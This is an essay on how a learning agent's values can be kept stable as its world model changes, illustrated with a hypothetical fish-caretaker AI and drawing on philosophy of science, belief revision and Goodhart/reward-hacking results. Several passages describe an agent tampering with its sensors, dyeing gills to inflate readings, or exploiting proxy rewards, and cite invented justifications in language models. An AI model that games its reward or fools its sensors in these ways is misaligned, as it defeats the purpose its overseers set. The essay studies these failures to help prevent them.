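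One reply is that the programmers could give a score of zero to any history in which the caretaker interfered with its counter, since a history includes the agent's actions as well as its readings. But the history records actions only as commands, such as an instruction to move an arm to a certain position. Whether that command interferes with the counter depends on where the counter is, and the agent relies on its world model to locate it. The programmers can list forbidden commands, which is stable but easy to get around, or they can forbid interference, which requires a concept that may change as the agent learns.

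### Red gills and healthy fish

An agent can also go wrong without tampering with its sensors, because different states of the world can produce the same readings. Suppose the caretaker's sensor checks the gills of each of the 340 fish in the lake once. A healthy fish reads as red 95 percent of the time and a sick one 10 percent of the time. The agent aims to get as many red readings as possible.

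The agent can afford either medicine or a dye that may turn gills red. With the medicine, 306 fish will be healthy and 34 sick, for an expected 294.1 red readings. Without it, half the fish will be sick and the agent expects 178.5. If the dye works, each fish will have a 95 percent chance of reading red, for an expected 323 red readings. If it doesn't work, the agent again expects 178.5. The dye is therefore the better choice once the agent is more than 80 percent sure that it works.

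A small update, from 79 to 81 percent, therefore leads the caretaker to leave 170 fish sick instead of 34. The two plans score equally at 80 percent, so by the caretaker's own standard almost nothing has changed. It had only ever valued the readings, though an observer would probably say it had stopped caring about health and started caring about colour. Further learning makes this problem worse, because an agent that understands the world better will find more ways to produce the readings it wants.

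To help with this, the programmers could score ten years of readings instead of one, since sick fish die sooner, or add sensors for weight or swimming speed. But if each reading is as likely in one state of the world as in another, whatever the agent does, no utility function over readings alone can rank one above the other. An eel that has left for the Atlantic will never pass the sensor again. A lake with ten eels at sea therefore gets the same score as one whose ten missing eels died on the way out, even if the programmers care about the difference.

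Quine thought that physical objects are posits, which we adopt because they help us predict experience, and that our evidence for them differs only in degree from the evidence for Homer's gods. One can accept this as an account of knowledge and still want an agent that looks after fish to value the fish. If the agent valued only its sensor readings, fish would matter to it only as a way to predict and produce those readings.

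### Whether observation reports stay fixed

In the early 1930s, philosophers of the Vienna Circle disagreed about whether science has a fixed starting point in observation. Carnap held that "protocol sentences", the basic reports of what someone observed, need no verification. Neurath (1932), in *Protocol Sentences*, replied that scientists can discard these reports like any other sentence, and compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea.

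Neurath imagined a scholar named Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon's left hand writes that the only thing in the room a minute ago was a table, and the right hand writes that it was a bird. We must give up at least one report, although we may not be able to tell which. Neurath concluded that a report can also conflict with a system of laws and other reports, and that scientists may then choose to give up the report.

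The caretaker would face the same choice if two counters at the outlet recorded 40 and 400 fish for the same night. An agent that wants many fish to pass has to reject at least one of these numbers. An agent that values high numbers on the counters can accept both, since the counters did display them. Neurath allowed that one can describe the marks on Kalon's paper without contradiction, but pointed out that one can't verify marks as such. Likewise, a reading is safe from revision only as long as it isn't taken as a claim about fish.

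Even a history of nothing but readings depends on memory. Neurath argued that today's Robinson Crusoe has the same relation to yesterday's Crusoe as he has to Friday, so a person's own old notes have no special authority. An agent that scores its whole history has to trust its stored record, and an error in that record could change the score of long-past events.

Paul Feyerabend argued in 1958 that a change of theory can alter what a report means even if nobody withdraws the report. His essay, published in Spanish as *Hacia una interpretación realista de la experiencia* (Feyerabend 2017), distinguishes how people use an observation sentence from what it asserts. The sentence's use consists of the situations in which observers accept or reject it, provided they decide quickly and nearly always agree. In Feyerabend's example, people first take "red" to describe a property of a glowing lamp.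 They then learn that the wavelength an observer measures depends on how fast the lamp and the observer are moving relative to each other, so "red" turns out to describe a relation between them. Everyday use of the word need not change, since a red lamp would have to approach at about a fifth of the speed of light to look green.

Feyerabend concluded that our theories determine how we interpret our observation language, and that the interpretation changes when the theories do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* explains that this reverses the view of the logical positivists, who thought that theories got their meaning from observation. In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend similarly argued that absorbing an old theory into a new one can change the meanings of the old theory's observation terms as well as its theoretical ones.

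Tying an agent's values to the use of observation terms, rather than their interpretation, might protect those values from changes in theory. If the utility function depends only on when the sensor reports "red", a new theory of colour doesn't affect it unless the theory also changes when the sensor gives that report. Feyerabend thought that use could change too, since people once treated "devil" as an observation term and no longer do, while "velocity" has become one. But he conceded that scientists don't always reinterpret their observations when they adopt a new theory, and he presented the dispute as one between ideals of knowledge. His thesis that theory determines the interpretation of observation terms is therefore a weak guide to what a learning agent will do.

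### Sentences that every observer accepts

Quine's later account of observation sentences is the main reply to the claim that theory shapes everything we observe. He defines an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict given the same stimulation. The philosopher N. R. Hanson had objected that a physicist sees an X-ray tube where a beginner sees a glass and metal instrument full of wires. Quine answered that what counts as an observation depends on the community. "That's an X-ray tube" may be an observation sentence among physicists, but only plainer sentences qualify among speakers in general.

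The caretaker's programmers could apply this test to the world models that the agent might adopt. A sentence would qualify if the same readings led the agent to accept it under every model. "There's an eel in the trap" fails if one model classifies lampreys as eels. "There's something long and slippery in the trap" may pass, and "the trap's sensor reads 1" almost certainly will. As the programmers allow for more models, fewer sentences qualify, and the remaining sentences contain less information about the lake.

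This answers Hanson better than it answers Neurath. Observers may agree about a sentence at the time and still have reason to reject it later, and Quine held that no statement is immune to revision. The account also applies to whole sentences, not to the words in them. "There's an eel" may be firmly tied to what the caretaker sees, but the caretaker's utility function also has to count eels it can't see, and the word "eel" still depends on theory when applied to those.

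Cornwell gives another reason to think that some observations stay the same when theory changes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, even to people who know they are equal. Beliefs about appearances can therefore survive a change in beliefs about the world. They aren't completely independent of those beliefs, since hearing "That's Mary" may be enough to make a distant figure look like Mary. Cornwell also holds that beliefs about appearances don't guide behaviour directly and serve only as evidence about how things are. An agent that valued appearances would be treating its evidence as its goal.

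### Valuing what causes the readings

Hibbard's model-based utility functions keep readings as evidence and place the value in what lies behind them. The agent first uses its history h to find the most probable model of its environment, q. It then considers the hidden histories z that could have produced its readings according to that model, and averages their utilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), summed over all hidden histories z.

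For the caretaker, z includes which fish are healthy. If the caretaker knows the dye doesn't cure anything, it expects 306 healthy fish with the medicine and 170 with the dye, so it chooses the medicine, no matter how sure it is that the dye would fool the sensor.

Hibbard works through two small examples in which an agent can overwrite its own observations. In one, the agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches a variable in its environment. It can observe this variable directly unless it overwrites the reading, and the variable may take a new random value every fourth step. By observing the variable, the agent can predict it on three steps out of four and guess correctly half the time on the other, for an average score of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to overwrite them.

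In these examples, the agent does better by observing honestly because it scores by tracking something it can't otherwise predict. Hibbard acknowledges that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic world would gain nothing by continuing to observe, and that two examples don't prove the general case. The examples do show that an agent can value something other than its sensor readings and still have a reason to protect its sensors.

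The difficulty is that the programmers must specify the hidden variable before the agent has learned its model. They might describe it as whatever in a fish makes its gills red, and leave the agent to find something in its model that fits the description. Hibbard accepts that several things may fit, and that what fits may change as the agent learns.

Suppose the caretaker's first model has a single variable for a fish's health. The caretaker then learns to distinguish low blood oxygen from infection, either of which can make gills pale. If 300 fish have enough oxygen and 240 are free of infection, its score could be 300 or 240, depending on which variable it counts. The programmers could tell it to use whichever variable predicts gill colour better. But if the two are almost equally good, a few more photographs could change which one is better and shift the score by 60. The same kind of jump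 occurred when two translations made almost equally good predictions.

The score that Hibbard's agent assigns can also jump, because the agent uses only the most probable model. Suppose one model has a probability of 51 percent and identifies health with oxygen, and another has a probability of 49 percent and identifies it with freedom from infection. If the probabilities swap, the score falls from 300 to 240. If the agent instead averaged the two models' scores, weighted by probability, the score would fall only from 270.6 to 269.4.

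Hibbard also proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent won't choose to modify its utility function. That result doesn't prevent these jumps, because it covers choices the agent makes by comparing possible futures, and the jumps happen when the agent learns a new model from past data. The agent's description of what to value stays the same, but it now fits something else in the model.

The programmers can make a jump less likely by tying the hidden variable to more observations. They might say that a healthy fish has red gills, swims strongly and usually survives the winter. A few photographs of gills will then no longer determine whether the variable matches oxygen or freedom from infection, if oxygen explains only the gills and the swimming while freedom from infection explains all three signs. The dye is an even worse candidate, because it explains only the gills. But if two variables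 explain all the signs almost equally well, the match can still switch after a small update.

### How close to the readings a goal should be

The programmers could place the caretaker's goal at several distances from its readings:

| What the agent values | What could change the goal's content | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reports "red" | A new sensor or list of readings | The agent tampers with the sensor |
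| The fish have red gills | A new theory of colour or a new way of classifying fish | The agent dyes the gills |
| The fish have whatever normally makes gills red | A new explanation of gill colour, as well as the changes above | The agent keeps infected fish supplied with oxygen |
| The fish are healthy | Any change in what the agent counts as health | The agent's idea of health differs from the programmers' |

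Goals near the top of the table are steadier but easier to satisfy without helping the fish, because a utility function that never needs translating can use only what all the agent's possible models have in common. If the agent might adopt any model at all, those models share little except the readings.

How closely to tie an agent's values to observation depends on which updates the programmers expect. An agent that may replace its whole theory of physics, like the one de Blanc described, might have to rely on thermometer readings to keep its goal of a steady temperature. The caretaker is more likely to learn about breeding, diet and disease, and every model it adopts will probably include fish. Tying its goal to the sensor would protect the goal if the caretaker lost the concept of a fish, which is unlikely, but would also give the caretaker a reason to fool the sensor with every new dye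 it discovered.

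## Revising values piece by piece

A caretaker that values fish, and not just sensor readings, needs a concept of fish that can change as the caretaker learns. One way to control these changes is to revise one concept at a time and use the rest of the model to decide what the revised concept refers to.

### Rebuilding a ship at sea

The idea of piecemeal revision goes back to Neurath's sailors, who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. *Neurath's Ship Metaphor* (Zovko and Renić, 2024) traces the comparison through three decades of Neurath's writing. In the 1913 version, the sailors replace one plank after another, which gradually changes the shape of the whole ship. A 1921 essay against Oswald Spengler adds that when the sailors take away a beam, they must put in a new one at once, using the rest of the ship as support. Neurath's reason was holist, in that he held that thinkers always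 deal with a network of concepts too large to survey at once, so they have to let new concepts grow out of old ones.

Quine used the boat comparison repeatedly. He put philosophers and scientists in the same boat, with no way to inspect it from outside. In 1981 he described a philosopher who tentatively believes all of the inherited theory but also believes that some unidentified parts of it are wrong. The caretaker is in a similar position, because it can compare its concept of a fish only with its other concepts, not with a finished account of what fish are.

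As a procedure for an agent with values, the comparison comes to this:

1. Find the concept that a new finding affects, and hold the rest of the model fixed.
2. List what the concept might now pick out.
3. Use the fixed beliefs to choose among these candidates.
4. Score outcomes with the revised concept, treat it as fixed, and go on to the next finding.

*Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes how explanations of disease changed from spirits and curses to miasmas and then to bacteria. Someone who wanted to prevent disease could have kept that goal throughout, because people could still recognise fevers and deaths as the explanations changed.

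Zovko and Renić object that the comparison with repairing a ship at sea is unrealistic. A ship that loses a plank at sea sinks, they argue, and every sailor knows that such repairs need a dock. Their objection doesn't refute piecemeal revision, but some concepts are hard to replace one at a time. Block's physics students had to learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together. If an agent tried to replace "mass" alone, the laws it needed to judge the new concept would change too. "Fish" looks easier to replace, since the caretaker can recognise gills, water and photographs without that concept.

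### Changing as little as possible

Holding the rest of the model fixed isn't always possible, because a finding may conflict with several beliefs that can't all be true. The agent then has to give something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes the standard theory of how to choose, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. If K is everything the agent believes, including all the logical consequences, then accepting a finding p takes two steps:

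K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

The agent first gives up its belief in ¬p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply ¬p, and then adds p.

To decide which other beliefs go, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1988) ranked beliefs by entrenchment. A law of nature usually ranks above a single fact, because it explains more. Their ranking has to meet five conditions:

- If q is at least as entrenched as p, and r as q, then r is at least as entrenched as p.
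- A belief is never more entrenched than something that follows from it.
- "p and q" is as entrenched as the weaker of the two.
- Sentences the agent doesn't believe are at the bottom.
- Only logical truths are at the top.

When the agent gives up p, it keeps another belief q exactly if "p or q" is more entrenched than p alone.

Suppose the programmers install a copy of the caretaker at a lake in the Amazon basin with 300 catfish, 40 arapaima (a very large river fish) and 20 lungfish, all healthy. Its score is 360. Three of its beliefs matter here:

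| Belief | Entrenchment |
|---|---|
| Lungfish are fish | 1 |
| No fish needs to breathe air | 2 |
| Arapaima are fish | 5 |

From these it has inferred that lungfish and arapaima don't need air. In fact, adults of both drown if they can't reach the surface.

The rule is easier to apply by adding up, for each possible state of affairs, the entrenchments of the beliefs in the table that would be false in it. After a finding, the agent believes whatever is true in all the possibilities with the lowest total among those that fit the finding. If the caretaker learns that lungfish need air, the lowest total is 1, for the possibility that lungfish aren't fish. Giving up the rule about air would give a total of 2. A theorem that Adam Grove proved in 1988 implies that choosing the possibilities with the lowest total always agrees with some entrenchment ranking.

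Popular summaries of belief revision theory are less reliable than the theory itself when they advise changing as few beliefs as possible. Rott criticises this advice in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*. When a finding contradicts what an agent believes, any two consistent and logically complete ways to accept it will each change some belief that the other leaves alone. Neither makes strictly fewer changes, so the agent needs a ranking to choose between them.

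Rott also shows that the advice to give up the less entrenched of two conflicting beliefs can be wrong. Suppose the caretaker believes that its boat is moored, with entrenchment 1, and that the lake has no caimans, with entrenchment 2. It therefore also believes, with entrenchment 2, that either the boat isn't moored or there are no caimans. If it now sees a caiman, it has to give up either this either-or belief or the belief that the boat is moored. It sensibly keeps the belief about the boat, even though that belief is less entrenched, because it only held the either-or belief on the grounds that there were no caimans.

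None of this guarantees that a finding about caimans leaves beliefs about boats alone. Logicians have proposed a separate condition for that. If an agent's beliefs divide into two groups with no subject matter in common, a finding about the subject of one group shouldn't change the beliefs in the other. The standard postulates don't imply this condition, so adopting it further restricts which rankings an agent may use. It may be the most useful condition for programmers worried about holism, although a radical holist would deny that beliefs ever divide this way.

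### Lungfish before arapaima, and after

The caretaker now receives two reports, one that lungfish need air and one that arapaima do.

If the lungfish report comes first, the caretaker gives up the belief that lungfish are fish and concludes that they aren't. Its score for the lake falls to 340. When it then learns about arapaima, it has to give up either the belief that arapaima are fish, at a penalty of 5, or the rule that no fish needs air, at a penalty of 2, so it gives up the rule. Nothing now counts against lungfish being fish, but the caretaker still excludes them, because it has already made their exclusion part of the fixed structure and the arapaima report doesn't conflict with it.

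If the arapaima report comes first, the caretaker gives up the rule straight away. The lungfish report then conflicts with nothing, and the lungfish stay in.

| | Lungfish report first | Arapaima report first |
|---|---|---|
| Given up after the first report | Lungfish are fish | No fish needs to breathe air |
| Given up after the second report | No fish needs to breathe air | Nothing |
| Final score for the lake | 340 | 360 |

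Both caretakers have heard the same evidence and agree about how every animal in the lake breathes, but only one of them will protect the lungfish.

Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, derive a result from the standard postulates that shows when this can happen. If a second finding q is consistent with what the agent believes after the first finding p, then

(K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ (p ∧ q),

so the two steps have the same effect as learning both things at once. Order can therefore matter only if, in at least one of the two orders, the later finding contradicts what the agent then believes. Here the arapaima report contradicts the caretaker's beliefs when it comes second. Had the caretaker received both reports together, it would have given up the rule, at a cost of 2, and kept the lungfish.

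The caretaker would do a little better if it remembered why it had excluded lungfish. Some models of belief revision separate basic beliefs from derived ones, and discard a derived belief when it loses its support. The caretaker derived the exclusion from the rule about air, so it would drop the exclusion when it dropped the rule. But the old belief that lungfish are fish wouldn't return by itself, so the caretaker would have no opinion about whether to count them.

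A more complete solution is to keep the original ranking and every report, and to recalculate which possibility has the lowest penalty after each new report. The caretaker would still exclude lungfish after the lungfish report, but it would take them back after the arapaima report, since giving up the rule alone has a penalty of 2 and excluding lungfish as well has a penalty of 3. In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed postulates with a similar effect. One requires that learning p, and then something that rules p out, has the same effect as learning only the latter. So if the lungfish report turned out to be false, the caretaker would return to its original beliefs. Without such a requirement, it might go on neglecting lungfish because of a report it no longer believed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that opinions differ widely on the specific methods proposed for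 repeated revision.

This solution also departs from Neurath, because the caretaker would start from its stored old beliefs, like a sailor rebuilding from plans of the original ship. This works only while those beliefs still make sense to the caretaker. "No fish needs to breathe air" means much the same before and after these reports, but an agent that has replaced classical physics with quantum physics may be unable to use its old beliefs about atoms as a starting point.

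Keeping the original ranking also ignores that the ranking itself might need to change. Friedman and Halpern point out that being told something one already believes may strengthen the belief, and so affect what one gives up later. If a zoologist had first confirmed that lungfish are fish, that belief might have become more entrenched, rising from 1 to 3. The caretaker would then have responded to the lungfish report by giving up the rule about air, and its score would have stayed at 360. The zoologist's message would thus have determined what the caretaker protected without changing any of its beliefs about the lake.

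For the same reason, programmers can't tell from a list of an agent's beliefs how it will revise its values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Two caretakers could likewise both count lungfish, one because of labelled photographs and the other because of a theory about breathing, and they would respond differently to the first report.

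### Changing a preference directly

Programmers may also want to change what the agent prefers, without any new finding about fish. In 1995, Sven Ove Hansson modelled this by treating a new preference as an input, just like a new belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences uses mustard brands to illustrate the difficulty. Someone who likes brand A best, then B, then C, tires of A and comes to prefer C to it. This doesn't settle where B belongs. If only C moves, the new order is C, A, B. If only A moves, the new order is B, C, A, which makes B the favourite even though the new preference concerned only A and C.

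The same could happen with a caretaker that ranked arapaima above catfish and catfish above lungfish. If the programmers told it to put lungfish above arapaima, it might start to favour catfish over everything else. One solution is for the programmers to specify which item moves while the others keep their places.

*Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, extends this approach to cases where an agent discovers a possibility it had not foreseen, and also tries to keep changes minimal. Eels at sea are such a possibility, and minimal change alone doesn't determine how the caretaker should rank them.

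### Where a long series can end

An agent that revises its concepts piece by piece can always judge a new concept using most of its old ones. If the caretaker has 40 concepts and replaces one, it can check the replacement against the other 39. A proposal to let "fish" cover water fleas would conflict with its photographs, its surveys and its beliefs about what fish eat.

But the procedure doesn't limit how much the caretaker's concepts can change in total. After 40 replacements it may have none of its original concepts, although each step left the other 39 unchanged. Neurath accepted this in his 1921 essay, where the sailors can eventually give the ship an entirely new shape, and in a 1944 version they turn a clumsy, rounded vessel into a more fishlike one. This is progress for a science, but it could be a failure for an agent that is supposed to keep its goal, and no single step would reveal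 it.

Suppose the caretaker still counts lungfish as fish, and then learns that they are more closely related to frogs than to arapaima. Later it adopts the practice, common in modern zoology, of recognising only groups that include all the descendants of a common ancestor. Any such group that contains both arapaima and lungfish also contains frogs, herons and people. If the lake has 500 healthy frogs, the score rises from 360 to 860, and the caretaker might drain the deep water to make room for more of them. A caretaker that had excluded lungfish could adopt the same practice without counting frogs, because catfish and arapaima belong to a group that leaves frogs out. Whether the caretaker counts frogs as fish could therefore depend on the order of two early reports about breathing.

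The fixed beliefs might prevent this. If the caretaker's belief that frogs aren't fish is more entrenched than the zoological practice, the belief will keep the practice out of the caretaker's utility function. But which is more entrenched depends on the earlier revisions. To limit the total change, programmers would need to measure the change at each step and add up the amounts, which piecemeal revision doesn't require.

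### Whether the values are still the same

Whichever report came first, the caretaker could say it had corrected a mistake, either about whether lungfish count as fish or about how fish breathe. In both cases it could claim to have cared about fish all along.

Some people who debate how values respond to new world models think that a value generally stays the same and only its description changes. For example, people kept valuing one another after many of them stopped believing in immortal souls and came to think that people are made of atoms. On this view, someone who loses faith in God is like a child who comes home expecting a cake and finds that nobody baked one. The child still likes cake, but the world has turned out to contain less of what the child values. The former believer uses the old values to look for other things of value.

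Their opponents reply that a believer may think God is what makes other things good, and may be unable to conceive of a world without God, whereas the child's other pleasures don't depend on the cake. They consider the person who has lost their faith a new agent with the same body and legal name, whom the believer would never have accepted as an heir. They also argue that medieval people were never persuaded to value human beings without souls, but were replaced by later generations who inherited the word "human" and used it for a different concept.

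The believer's refusal to accept an heir is weak evidence, since a religion may encourage its followers to think that way, and former believers may deny that they became someone else. On the other side, some people who hold that values always survive suggest defining values as whatever withstands a change of model. That would make their claim true by definition, and it would no longer reassure the caretaker's programmers. An agent that had stopped looking after lungfish and catfish would still count as having kept its "real" values, as long as it had kept any of them.

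Economists have had a similar debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changing information about prices and incomes, can explain even addiction and fashion. Economists then largely stopped discussing changes of preference. The entry expresses doubt that changes of belief can account for every case. Richard Jeffrey's formal model lets preferences change with beliefs, but it assumes that the agent's scores for complete possible worlds never change. An agent that adopts a new world model can't simply rely on that assumption, because its list of possible worlds may change.

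An agent's own account of which values it preserved may also be unreliable. Before reliable contraception, people valued both having children and enjoying sex, and the two usually came together. Many people now pursue sexual pleasure without having children, and regard this as consistent with what people really valued before. A survey taken before contraception would probably have produced mixed answers on this. People may therefore be calling whichever values happened to survive their "true values" in hindsight.

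Each of the two caretakers can sincerely say that its goal has stayed the same, yet they disagree about whether lungfish are fish. A better test than their own accounts would be to ask the programmers, before either report arrives, whether an animal that needs air could still count as a fish. If they say yes, the caretaker that excluded lungfish has lost part of its goal. If they have never thought about it, the original goal may not have settled the question, and neither caretaker has clearly departed from it.

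### Keeping the old model and adding patches

When people learn a new physical theory, they often keep an everyday model in which people and objects are basic. They still express their values in terms of that model and use physics only for particular predictions. For example, a doctor can relieve a patient's pain without deciding which arrangements of particles count as pain.

This habit would help an imaginary robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. The robot's utility function refers to coins. A prankster replaces its world model with one of particle physics, which doesn't include coins, and the robot crashes. It could have carried on if it had kept its old model and used physics only to predict where a dropped coin would roll.

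The caretaker could similarly keep the concept of a fish that it learned from photographs and surveys, and use genetics only to predict which animals will catch a disease. It would then know that lungfish are related to frogs without counting frogs as fish. But it would have two models that may conflict, and it would need a rule for when to trust each. Patches also work best in situations that the old model already covers. They offer people little help in deciding how to value copied or merged minds, if such minds ever exist.

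## Requiring successive translations to be continuous

Piecemeal revision limits how many concepts an agent replaces at once, but a single replacement can still change its scores a lot, as when the caretaker began to count frogs. A third remedy limits the change in the scores. If two world models are close, the agent must give them utility functions that are also close. De Blanc similarly asked for nearly isomorphic models to get a nearly isomorphic map, but that requirement still let the agent with two rooms reverse its values.

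Write U_M for the utility function that the agent uses with model M. The condition is that, for every pair of models M and M′,

distance(U_M, U_M′) ≤ L · distance(M, M′),

where L is a fixed number. If L is 2 and two models are 0.01 apart, their utility functions can be at most 0.02 apart. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity.

### Two distances to choose

The condition is undefined until the programmers choose a distance between models and a distance between utility functions. If they set the distance between any two different models to 1, and scores run from 0 to 1, then every translation meets the condition with L = 1, including one that reverses all the agent's values.

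To compare utility functions, the programmers first need a common scale, because doubling every score changes none of the agent's choices. They could give the worst outcome 0 and the best 1. They also need outcomes that both models can describe, such as the state of a particular lake in a particular year.

The distance between models is harder to choose. KL divergence was a poor guide to whether two agents shared a natural latent, and it has a similar weakness when used to compare neural networks. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of networks that includes language models and image classifiers. They proved that the divergence between two networks' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to matching their internal representations.

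Suppose two classifiers both give a photograph a probability of 0.999 of showing an eel. The first gives "lamprey" 0.0009 and "perch" 0.0001, and the second gives them the other way round. The divergence between the classifiers is less than 0.002 nats, but their odds of a lamprey against a perch differ by a factor of 81. If the agent's programmers told it to value eels and whatever most resembles them, it would protect lampreys with the first classifier and perch with the second.

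Nielsen and colleagues then defined a distance that compares the logarithms of probabilities, so that ratios between very small probabilities affect the result. They proved that the dissimilarity between two networks' representations is at most 2M times this distance, where M is the number of dimensions. This has the same form as the continuity condition, with 2M in place of L. The bound is weak for a network with thousands of dimensions, although wider networks tended to be closer by this distance in their experiments on artificial data.

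Even with well-chosen distances, continuity can't be the only requirement. An agent that gave every state of every model a score of 0.5 would satisfy it with L = 0 and would have no reason to do anything.

### Why scores must be close for every outcome

Suppose an old utility function U and a new one U′ differ by at most ε for every outcome. Let a be the best option according to U, and b the best according to U′. Then

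U(b) ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the two functions are never more than ε apart, and the middle step holds because b is the best option under U′. An agent that chooses with the new function therefore loses at most 2ε, as measured by the old one. The same bound holds for plans with uncertain outcomes if both functions are used with the same probabilities, because an expected score is an average of scores that each change by at most ε.

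The limit can't be any lower. If the old function scores two options 0.52 and 0.50 and ε is 0.01, the new function may score both 0.51. The agent might then take the worse option and lose 0.02.

What the programmers translate matters for an agent that collects a score at every step. Let γ be the discount factor, meaning a score one step later counts γ times as much. If γ = 0.99 and scores are between 0 and 1, the agent can collect at most 100. If the translation changes each step's score by at most 0.001, the total for any plan changes by at most 0.1, and the agent loses at most 0.2 out of 100 by its old standard.

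The programmers might instead translate the agent's estimates of each state's long-run value, so that it doesn't have to plan again. Suppose these estimates are also off by at most 0.1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound that Singh and Yee proved in 1994: an agent that acts on such estimates can lose up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the error. Here that is 198 times 0.1, or almost 20 out of 100. The loss can be this large because the agent relies on the faulty estimates at each step, and the losses add up. Programmers should therefore translate the utility function and let the agent plan again.

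Closeness on average does not give the same protection. Suppose the caretaker can bring about 1,000 different states of the lake, and the old and new functions give the same value to 999 of them. In the remaining state, the lake is so crowded with eels that they are about to suffocate. The old function gives this state 0 and the new one gives it 1, so the average difference is only 0.001. But if the best of the other states has a value of 0.9, the caretaker will create the crowded lake and lose 0.9 as measured by the old function. If the two functions had instead differed by at most 0.001 on every state, it could have lost at most 0.002.

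*Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a similar failure in traffic control. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed looks like a good substitute for the true goal. But a policy that maximised average speed did worse on the true goal than typical human driving. Speed and the true goal were correlated in the situations that normal driving produces, and the new policy produced different situations.

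*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves a lower bound on the true improvement in such cases. If r is the correlation between the two scores under the old behaviour, the true improvement is at least r times the gain in the substitute score, minus a penalty that grows as r falls and as the new behaviour departs further from the old. Even with a correlation of 0.9, a plan that made a one-in-a-hundred situation permanent would have to raise the substitute score by more than four standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

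Errors that cancel out can also be harmful. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), the true score V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the substitute score is V plus a random error with a mean of zero and a variance of 4. Otherwise, it equals V. The substitute is right on average at every level of V, but almost all of its very high scores come from cases where V is between −1 and 1 and the error is large. Selecting for ever higher substitute scores therefore brings the average of V towards a limit of 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but higher values of V in that range are more likely to be selected.) Selecting on V itself would raise its average without limit.

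The harm an optimiser does depends on how often large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that optimising a substitute is more likely to be useless or harmful when its errors have a long-tailed distribution, in which very large errors are rare but not negligible. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the harm depends on where the errors occur. In one of its cases, the largest errors tend to occur where the true score is lowest, so raising the substitute score makes very bad outcomes more likely. Limiting the difference between the two scores for every outcome rules out both problems, because it doesn't allow large errors.

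### Scores that move smoothly and actions that jump

A small change in an agent's scores may completely change what it does. Suppose the caretaker scores the lake 0.501 with a screen across the outlet and 0.500 without one. If an update lowers the first score by 0.002, the caretaker will remove the screen.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proved that this can happen whenever two actions tie, for the same reason that de Blanc's best map could jump. An agent's long-run scores change by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the change in its reward function, but an arbitrarily small change can make either tied action the only best one. The same thing happens to an agent that breaks ties at random. With four tied actions, it takes each a quarter of the time, but the slightest bonus for one makes it take that one every time.

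The 2ε bound means that the agent loses almost nothing by its own standard when it switches between nearly tied options. The jump matters if the options differ in some way that the utility function leaves out. Xu thinks this is common in language models, where a reward for correct final answers may score honest reasoning and an invented justification equally. For the caretaker, two ways of controlling weeds might leave the same number of healthy fish although one kills the herons. A tiny update could then determine whether the herons die. Xu points out that programmers can also use this sensitivity, since a small penalty for dead herons is enough to make the caretaker choose the method that spares them.

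Programmers can also make the agent's behaviour continuous by having it choose at random, with better options more likely. Xu shows that a standard way of doing this, entropy regularisation, makes the policy a Lipschitz continuous function of the reward. For two options whose scores differ by Δ, the agent takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/τ)), where τ sets the amount of randomness. With τ = 0.1, the update about the screen changes the chance of keeping it from 50.2 to 49.8 percent. However, the agent also often takes the worse option when the choice is clear, for example 27 percent of the time when the scores differ by 0.1.

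### Replacing sameness with a distance

Computer scientists had a similar problem with bisimulation, the idea de Blanc borrowed for comparing models. Two states of a model are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Bisimilar states can safely be merged, but the slightest difference in a reward or a probability stops two states from being bisimilar.

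Suppose the caretaker can release young eels from either of two jetties. From the east jetty, they reach a good feeding ground with probability 0.50, and from the west jetty with probability 0.51. Otherwise they end up in a barren bay. They stay wherever they arrive. A year at the feeding ground is worth 1 and a year in the bay 0. The jetties aren't bisimilar, although for any practical purpose they are the same.

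Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2004, used an example like this to argue that exact bisimulation is too stringent. They replaced it with a distance. In its simplest form, the distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = the maximum over actions of [ |r(s) − r(t)| + γ · W ].

r is the reward for taking the action in that state. W is the smallest total we can get when we move probability to turn one state's distribution over next states into the other's, multiply each amount moved from u to v by d(u, v), and add the results. Since the distance appears on both sides of the equation, we compute it by setting every distance to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the distances converge.

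With γ = 0.9, the distance between the feeding ground and the bay is 1 for the difference now plus 0.9 times that same distance for later, which makes it 10. Turning one jetty's distribution into the other's means moving 0.01 of probability a distance of 10, so the distributions are 0.1 apart. Because the jetties bring the same immediate reward, the distance between them is this 0.1 discounted by γ, or 0.09.

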